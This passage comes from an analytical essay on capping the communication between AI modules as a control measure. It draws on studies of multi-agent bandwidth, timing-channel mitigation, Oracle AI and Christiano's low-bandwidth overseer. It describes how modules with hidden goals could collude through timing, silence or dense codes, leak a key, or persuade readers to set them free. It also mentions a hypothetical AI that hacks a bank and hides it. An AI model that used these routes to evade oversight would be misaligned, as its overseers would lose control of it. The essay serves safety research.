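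Monitoring may become harder even if depth does not grow. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models reason without writing anything down, and how well they can control the contents of their chain of thought. Better text prediction and some changes in architecture improve unwritten reasoning. Training by trial and error and data generated by other models can increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models scale up. This suggests that a narrow channel with a fixed R may restrain a module less as the module gets better at reasoning between messages.

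### Teams that learn what to send

Unlike language models, which start with a code that people wrote, agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning usually have to develop their own by trial and error while they learn a joint task. In *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026) tested how much performance such teams lose when they have less bandwidth to communicate.

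One study measured bandwidth by multiplying how many numbers each agent sends per step by the number of exchanges in that step and by the share of the team that receives them. It trained teams separately for budgets of 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 on three tasks. In Predator-Prey, agents that see only nearby squares search a grid for a stationary target. In Traffic Junction, cars that can't see one another have to cross an intersection without colliding. In Navigation, agents move to separate goals without seeing the rest of the team.

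Several older methods use the same vector for an agent's own decisions and for its messages. A narrow channel then also leaves the agent with less room to think. Canesse and colleagues built a method called SLIM that keeps the two separate. Each agent makes its decisions with a wide vector of its own, and only the message has to be short. At a budget of 64 numbers, the average results were as follows:

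| Task | CommNet | IC3Net | TarMAC | CommFormer | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey, easy (steps, fewer is better) | 5.68 | 6.10 | 6.18 | 5.00 | 4.97 |
| Predator-Prey, medium | 24.78 | 20.14 | 17.86 | 14.06 | 12.57 |
| Traffic Junction, easy (success) | 31.2% | 85.8% | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99.3% |
| Traffic Junction, medium | 77.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| Navigation (reward) | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.64 | Failed to learn | 0.81 |

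As the bandwidth budget shrank, CommFormer performed much worse. CommNet and IC3Net either did poorly at every budget or collapsed quickly. TarMAC also declined, except in Navigation, where it was more stable. SLIM stayed close to its best results even at low budgets, with a small drop in Traffic Junction when the limit was severe.

SLIM is the relevant case for the safety argument, because modules with a narrow link can still have as much internal capacity as their designers give them. The collapse of the older methods is weaker evidence of how many bits the tasks need. At the widest budget, CommNet succeeded in only 31% of the easy traffic runs but 77% of the harder ones, so it must have had trouble with something other than bandwidth.

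Even the lowest budget, one number per step, allows 32 bits per step if each number has 32 bits. That is four times as many as the mail module's channel allows, and enough to identify any square on a grid of four billion. Canesse and colleagues leave the rounding of numbers out of their measure, so their results don't show what would happen at 8 bits or 1 bit.

Their agents can also store every past message and consult it later, which lets them use the total budget as well as the latest message. This helped in Predator-Prey, except at very low budgets, and in a fourth task, where each agent looks for a shape of a certain color in a picture. Canesse and colleagues suspect that such small messages can't separately encode what an agent saw, when it saw it and which agent it was. In principle, the agents could have spread this information over several steps, so a low R can be a practical obstacle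 to learning even where the total budget would be large enough.

### Messages of four bits

In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) tested agents whose messages were limited to 4 bits each. Each message names one of 16 entries in a codebook that the agents learn together. The agents also learn when a message is worth sending.

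| Method | Success rate | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 13.8% | 0 |
| Messages at random times | 22.1% | 1,400 |
| Scheduled messages | 26.5% | 850 |
| Full communication | 35.2% | 2,800 |
| Farooq and Iqbal's method | 38.8% | 800 |

The lead over full communication is 3.6 percentage points, only slightly more than the 3.4-point margin that Farooq and Iqbal report for full communication. The comparison with scheduled messages is clearer, because teams that learned what to send and when did much better than teams that sent scheduled messages with almost the same number of bits. Training can therefore improve performance a lot even when teams can send only a few bits.

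The count of 800 bits, or 200 messages of 4 bits each, leaves out what an agent can learn from silence. If full communication also consists of 4-bit messages, an episode offers about 700 opportunities to send one, and the choice of which 200 to use could carry up to about 600 further bits. The system's designers were trying to save bandwidth, so they had no reason to prevent agents from passing information through the timing of messages.

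The learned code was fairly dense. The agents used their 16 symbols evenly enough to convey 3.1 bits per message out of a possible 4, which fits the argument that tight limits encourage dense codes. The code was not entirely private, however. Farooq and Iqbal could sort the symbols into four groups, which mostly concerned targets, obstacles, requests for coordination and status updates, although 16 symbols are much easier to sort than 262,144.

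Other training methods prepare agents for a channel whose width changes. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated robots that send messages of 32 numbers, of which only the first few might arrive. The training procedure cut messages off at random points and penalized any loss in the team's expected score, which gave the robots a reason to put the most useful information first.

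The resulting teams scored about as well on average as teams trained with other methods, and they were more reliable when the channel was narrowest. A designer might train modules with a wide channel and narrow it before use, hoping to break the code they use to communicate. This is less likely to work if the modules have already experienced cuts to the channel during training. Engineers have an ordinary reason to include such cuts, since real networks sometimes lose data.

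### Training one network over slow links

Engineers who train large neural networks on computers in different places are also limited by bandwidth. In the usual method, each computer holds a copy of the network and works on different data, and they all exchange proposed changes after every step. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, in which each computer trains on its own for hundreds of steps between exchanges. With eight groups of computers, DiLoCo performed as well as the usual method while communicating 500 times less.

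A version from 2025, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different parts of the network at different times and shortens the numbers it sends to 4 bits each. It reached similar quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

Even so, the flow is very large compared with that of the mail module. For a network with a billion weights, one full exchange at 4 bits per weight takes 4 billion bits per computer. With one exchange every 500 steps, that averages 8 million bits per step. But these bits are used to train complete copies of a network, and each copy can afterwards run without any messages. Slow links between training sites therefore do little to keep modules from learning the same habits.

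A design closer to separate modules puts different layers of a network on different computers, which pass activations forward and gradients back. In 2025, Sameera Ramasinghe and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research confined both to a small set of directions that every computer knows in advance. This compressed the traffic up to a hundredfold without slowing the network's progress in training, and they ran billion-weight models over ordinary internet connections.

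A boundary that normally carries vectors of 4,096 16-bit numbers transmits 65,536 bits per token, and hundredfold compression reduces this to about 655. Parts of one network can evidently work together with about 1% of the bandwidth that engineers would usually give them, so the uncompressed width is a poor guide to what they need. But 655 bits is still about 36 times the size of an 18-bit token, and the result does not cover boundaries as narrow as 8 bits.

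### From useful cooperation to hidden goals

All these systems cooperate because training rewarded them for it. In Predator-Prey, SLIM's agents trained for 2,000 rounds of 500 episodes each, or a million episodes, on the same task that the researchers then tested. Modules would normally get no such practice at pursuing a hidden goal, since nobody scores them on it. They would have to reuse a code they learned for legitimate work, or a reward for something else would have to favor the hidden goal by accident. In this respect, the experiments probably make cooperation over a narrow channel look easier than it would be for modules with a hidden goal.

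In another respect, these simulations may make coordinating with few bits look harder. Their agents are small networks that have no knowledge beyond their task. SLIM's networks have 128 units in their hidden layers. A frontier model was trained on text about codes, data compression and protocols, and might be able to establish an efficient code with another copy of itself after little or no practice.

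Depth measurements are indirect for a different reason. A network's depth limits how long a hidden chain of computation can be, but the network may use that depth for harmless work. Some harmful habits take no planning, so even a shallow network may already have learned one.

A more direct experiment would plant a joint goal in two modules, reward them afterwards only for their ordinary work, and test whether they still pursue the planted goal as the channel narrows. It would also have to vary the number of steps separately from the bits per step, since Canesse and colleagues varied only the bits. Suppose one team had 8 bits per step over 1,000 steps and another had 80 bits per step over 100, giving both the same total budget. If they did equally well, the restraint would depend on the total. If the first team did much worse, a low R would itself restrain them, at least when modules have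 to learn their protocol.

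## Limits that still hold over many steps

A limit on bits per step weakens over time because the modules can send more bits at every step. A designer can instead limit the total number of bits sent over the system's whole life. If the mail module may send the ordering module at most B bits in total, and timing and silence carry no extra information, the mail module has at most 2ᴮ sequences of messages to choose from. This holds however long the modules run and however capable the mail module is. The guessing lemma requires this kind of limit.

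With B = 20, engineers can try all of the roughly one million sequences. They take a copy of the ordering module, fix its other inputs and its random numbers, feed it each sequence, and have a program flag suspicious orders. At 1,000 tests per second, this takes about 17 minutes, and nobody has to understand the mail module. With 40 bits, the same check takes 35 years. With 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ sequences, and the check would take 40 trillion years even at a billion tests per second.

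The check covers only the inputs that the engineers fixed. If an ordering module misbehaves only when a certain message arrives on a day with low stock, it will pass unless they also run the check with low stock. They can repeat the check for many realistic situations, but not for every possible one.

At 1 bit per step, the modules use up 20 bits in 20 steps. After 100 steps, which take a tenth of a second at 1,000 steps per second, there are too many possible sequences to test. After a million steps, the channel can have carried 125 kilobytes, or about 20,000 words of plain text. The cap on bits per FLOP suggested for language models has the same weakness, because the total number of bits allowed grows with the amount of computation.

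A system's "life" lasts as long as anything preserves the earlier messages. If the ordering module keeps its notes overnight, a limit of twenty bits a day restricts the rate of communication but not the total over the system's life.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) limit the length of answers from an Oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. The designer estimates the length of the shortest dangerous message, such as one that would persuade its reader to set the Oracle free, and allows only shorter answers.

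In Armstrong and O'Rourke's main example, the designer trusts messages of at most 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so answering it takes 10 bits. Two Oracles could each supply half of the answer. Each half is safe alone, but together they might form a dangerous message, and both Oracles would gain if it led to their release. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend checking the first half, rewarding the first Oracle and shutting it down before starting the second. If nobody can check the first half without the second, they consider the arrangement unsafe.

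This precaution removes a motive for collusion, but the reader still receives all 10 bits. It works for an Oracle that cares only about the reward for its current answer. A mesa-optimizer might have a goal beyond that reward, so a designer worried about one has to add up the bits from both Oracles.

### Outputs released on a schedule

A total cap also has to cover what an observer can learn from timing. Releasing every output on a fixed schedule would remove that information, but the schedule has to leave room for the slowest case, which makes everything slow. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, proposed a schedule that adapts. It works like this:

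1. A program called a mitigator sits between the system and the observer, and holds each output when it is finished.
2. The mitigator predicts when the next output will be ready, using only information that the observer may have.
3. If the output is ready by then, the mitigator releases it at exactly the predicted time. The observer could have worked out this time in advance and learns nothing from it.
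4. If the output is late, the observer sees that the prediction failed. The mitigator then switches to a slower schedule, for example one that allows twice as long for each output.

If the mitigator starts by allowing one millisecond and doubles the time after each failure, it allows more than a second after ten failures. Each failure therefore takes about twice as long to happen as the one before, so a run of length T can contain only about log₂ T failures.

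In a later paper, Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, extended the method to systems that answer requests from many users. If all requests are of one type, the timing of the answers leaks at most

log₂(M + 1) × (log₂(T + 1) + 1) bits,

where M is the number of requests and T is the running time, measured in units of the shortest prediction. The second factor is the largest possible number of periods between failures. Within a period, the schedule fixes everything except how many outputs the mitigator releases before the next failure. That number lies between 0 and M, so it conveys at most log₂(M + 1) bits.

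For a million requests over a million units of time, the bound is 417 bits, while a system that could shift each output by one unit at will could leak a million bits. For a billion requests over a billion units of time, the bound rises only to 924 bits. If each computation has a time limit, that limit can replace T in the formula, and the bound then grows only with the logarithm of the number of requests.

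The bound assumes that the observer is allowed to know when requests arrive and what type they are. If a secret influences either, it can leak through the predictions. The bound covers only timing, so the contents of the outputs need a separate limit.

Sorting requests into more types makes the predictions more accurate but gives them more ways to fail. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a web page that needs 49 requests to load. With two types, the page took almost three times as long to load as without the mitigator. With seven types, it took about 30% longer than without the mitigator, and the bound on the leak stayed below 850 bits for 100,000 requests, which is small for so much traffic but still enough for six 128-bit keys.

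Some secrets can also leak heavily even when the total leakage is low. In *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels*, Wei, Harris and colleagues used only loading time to guess which of 200 popular websites a Chrome browser was loading. With predictive mitigation, the correct site was among their top three guesses 10.7% of the time on average, but more than 90% of the time for nearly 9% of the sites.

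The method did worst on sites whose loading time was close to a point where the prediction doubles. Two sites that load almost equally fast can fall on opposite sides of such a point, and the mitigator then releases one much later than the other. Some sites were easier to identify with the mitigator than without it. This is consistent with the bound, because identifying one of 200 sites takes less than 8 bits.

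The idea might also limit the contents of messages between modules. A gatekeeper would have to predict the mail module's next message from things the ordering module may know anyway, such as the date and the earlier messages. A message that matches the prediction adds no information, because the ordering module could have predicted it too. If the gatekeeper closes the channel after ten failed predictions, then over a million steps with 8-bit messages, the mail module can choose when to depart from the predictions and which of 255 other messages to send each time. These choices carry about 257 bits in total, compared with 8 million bits on the open channel.

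Timing failures stay rare because a longer delay also works for every output that would have been ready sooner. But no single message about a shortage can replace all the others, so content failures stay rare only if the legitimate messages are predictable, as on a link that carries "nothing to report" almost every day. A link that carries new information about customers might reach its limit of ten failures in a morning.

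### Christiano's low-bandwidth overseer

A designer can also cap the total number of bits for each module and use a great many modules. Christiano proposed this as part of iterated amplification, a plan for training AI systems to do what a human overseer would want. The overseer answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones and giving these to assistants, which split them further. In the idealized version, all the assistants are copies of the overseer.

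Christiano, in *Universality and security amplification*, worries about what he calls attacks, which are inputs that turn a well-meaning copy against the user. For example, a clever argument might convince a copy to sabotage the work. Taking a vote among more copies doesn't help, because an argument that convinces one copy will convince the others. He therefore wants each copy to see only questions too simple to contain an attack.

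He measures a question's complexity by how many random questions one would have to draw before expecting to see it. He feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack, feels unsafe with 10³⁰, and doesn't know where in between the attacks would begin. William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, treats these figures as the sizes of a finite set of permitted inputs and calls a person restricted in this way a low-bandwidth overseer. He gives some examples of what would fit:

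| What one copy may see | 10⁸ possible inputs (27 bits) | 10³⁰ possible inputs (100 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Christiano bases his confidence in the lower figure on an estimate of how many questions people could test. Someone who wrote a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people would produce 2 million. He guesses that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so a small team could do the equivalent of checking 100 million random questions.

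Saunders points out that if the set of permitted inputs is finite, a lookup table of the human overseer's responses could replace the overseer. At 30 seconds per response, a table with 10⁸ entries would take about 500 person-years to write, which a large company could afford, but nobody could write one with 10³⁰ entries.

The limit covers both the original question a copy receives and the answers its assistants send back. However, a copy can pass on material without reading it. For example, a copy that receives a question about a long contract can send page 2 to one assistant and page 3 to another. The whole system can therefore process any amount of information, although no copy ever reads more than a sentence or so.

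The plan also requires that people can keep splitting complex questions into simpler ones. By Christiano's measure, a part is simpler than the whole if it could have come from many different questions. For example, "When did this happen?" might help someone work out whether an event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If every question has 16 parts, each part has to leave out about 5 bits about the question it came from.

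If all this works, it protects each copy from corrupting inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that the assembled system will behave well. Christiano gives an example in which one copy asks what the user wants, and another asks which behavior is best according to the answer. Both questions look harmless, but together they produce a system that optimizes for an approximate description of the user's wishes, which might have reason to resist correction. He also mentions that the group might favor certain patterns of behavior as they spread among the copies, and that these patterns could come to pursue their own goals.

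Limiting what each copy sees can't rule this out. Christiano hopes that a lookup table, used enough times, could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behavior, because otherwise the system would not be useful. But a system that can carry out any sophisticated plan can also carry out a harmful one. The system's safety therefore depends on how the overseer splits questions, which Christiano regards as an open theoretical problem.

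### What gets lost when people split a task

Wei Dai objected that people can't split up everything they know how to do. A translator may know a lot about French that comes to mind only when they read a whole sentence. Several translators who each see only two words can't use that knowledge, so the translation gets worse. Christiano expects that after enough splitting, the system might know no French at all and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. He thinks this may be acceptable if the system learns to make good use of outside sources, including human translators.

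In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai argues that the loss also affects safety. Understanding an ambiguous request, and judging how to help someone while keeping them in control, may depend on the same kind of knowledge that people can't put into words. A system that works only with fragments would then take requests too literally without detecting the error. Asking outside experts brings back the original dilemma, because exchanges long enough to convey what the system needs to learn might corrupt the experts.

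In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai gave the example of an AI that is told to make money and hacks a bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence, which he thought a reasonably capable system could avoid. In his view, the hacking would be a failure of alignment if, for example, the AI concealed it to prevent the user from correcting it. Saunders thought that tight limits might prevent bad intentions but leave the system incompetent, and that looser limits might make it competent but allow bad intentions. He wasn't sure that any setting in between would be good enough on both counts.

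Wei Dai also asked what the humans contribute if they only carry out small mechanical steps, like "human transistors", and why not write the algorithm directly. Christiano replied that people might be able to write an algorithm that works but is far too slow, and that amplification could train a fast system to approximate it. He added that even a person who sees only small inputs can do much more than hand-written code.

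A little evidence suggests that small pieces of the input can be enough for tasks that seem to need a view of the whole. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows. One might claim that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, defend that by describing the angle between two lines, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believes that the honest debater can win quite easily. If so, a system could in principle classify images even though no part of it sees more than a pixel. But three informal rounds are weak evidence about images in general, and they provide little evidence about tasks such as judging what a person wants.

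In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment to test how well very small modules can carry out a known plan. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call of a small language model, gpt-4.1-mini. Each call received only a fixed strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

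The system solved the puzzle without a mistake. The position of 20 disks on three pegs takes about 32 bits to describe, and the previous move adds a few more, so the message passed from each move to the next was near the lower end of Christiano's range. Over the whole run, these messages added up to more than 30 million bits. Limiting what each module sees therefore does not prevent a very long joint computation.

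The experiment is less relevant to Wei Dai's objection, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and tested only whether small pieces can execute a plan, not find one. A hidden process might also start with a plan from training, so the result is more worrying for safety than reassuring about lost competence.

### Deadlines, memory resets and single-use modules

Christiano's copies and the callers in the puzzle stop after one small task. This is the strictest way to limit T, the number of steps over which messages can accumulate. A looser way is to set a deadline, which has to be counted in steps because an 8-bit channel running at 1,000 steps per second could carry 28.8 million bits in an hour. If the ordering module may receive only two 8-bit messages before the designer shuts down the pair, engineers can test all 65,536 combinations, but two messages are too few for most jobs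 that need a conversation.

Designers can also let the modules keep running but erase their memory at intervals. Suppose the mail module has a 10,000-bit plan to send through the 8-bit channel, and the designer wipes the ordering module's memory every 100 steps. The ordering module can receive at most 800 bits between wipes.

But long tasks usually need notes that survive a reset. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a series of workers with limited time, each of whom may leave notes for the next. If the ordering module may keep a 500-bit note, it can have at most 1,300 bits from the mail module at any time, which is still far less than the whole plan.

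The ordering module may not need the whole plan at once, though. It could carry out each part as it arrives, or write parts into the comment field of an order and read them again later. Even modules with no memory can evaluate any formula over their joint inputs if they have a clock and enough steps. A reset therefore works best against harm that requires a module to hold a lot of information at once. A reset also erases the ordering module's record of half-finished deliveries and agreements with customers.

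Single-use modules need no resets, but they require many model calls and still have to pass on the state of the task. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, the model made roughly one mistake per thousand moves, so a single chain of calls would almost certainly have failed. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for several independent answers for each move and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of every other. By their formula, at that error rate, a two-vote lead would give a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a three-vote lead gives 99.9%. The run took more than three million calls. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

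The formula assumes that the calls make mistakes independently. Voting would not remove a harmful habit that all copies of a model learned in training, for the same reason that ten copies of Christiano's overseer would all fall for the same argument.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a single-use design, the counterfactual Oracle, that needs no limit on message length. Usually, the operators shut the Oracle down without a reward before reading its answer. Occasionally, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system later rewards the Oracle for how accurately it predicted what happened. An Oracle whose only goal is this reward gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it earns the reward only when nobody reads its answer.

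The Oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so its predictions can be wrong once they are published. In a simulation with 26 fictional companies, publishing a prediction changed the company's profit. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after the Oracle predicted 6. The Oracle's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody saw, but not for published ones. The design also works only for questions whose answers a program can check later, and it doesn't protect against an Oracle that has a goal other than its reward.

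### When a limit leaves room for useful work

Any limit on communication also restricts the work that the modules are supposed to do. Let U be the number of bits the useful task needs, and H the smallest number that would let the modules do harm, given everything they already know and can observe. A total cap of B bits helps only if

U ≤ B < H.

B should also be well below H, because a module that has received most of a harmful message may be able to guess the rest. If the harm requires steady control of an unstable system, the same comparison applies to bits per step.

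For example, a mail module tells an ordering module once a week which of four ranges demand falls in, which takes 2 bits. Only the mail module has a random 128-bit key that authorizes payments, and the designer wants to keep the key from the ordering module. In a year, the channel carries 104 bits. Even if the mail module used all of them to leak the key, the ordering module's chance of guessing it in one attempt would be at most 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. If the designer replaces the key every year, the leaked bits become useless and the count restarts. If nobody replaces it, the channel could carry the whole key in 64 weeks. The cap protects only the key, however, and a single 2-bit message could still trigger a plan that both modules learned in training.

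The condition fails if the mail module's job is to choose a supplier. Naming one of 8,000 suppliers takes 13 bits, whether it is the one with the best offer or the one that will pay a bribe, so any cap that allows the honest message also allows the corrupt one. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn about a similar problem with an Oracle that names the stock most likely to rise. If investors buy whatever it names, it can make almost any answer come true, and a harmful answer takes no more bits than an honest one. Narrowing the mail module's channel would only prevent it from doing its job. Somebody has to compare the offers to detect a corrupt choice.
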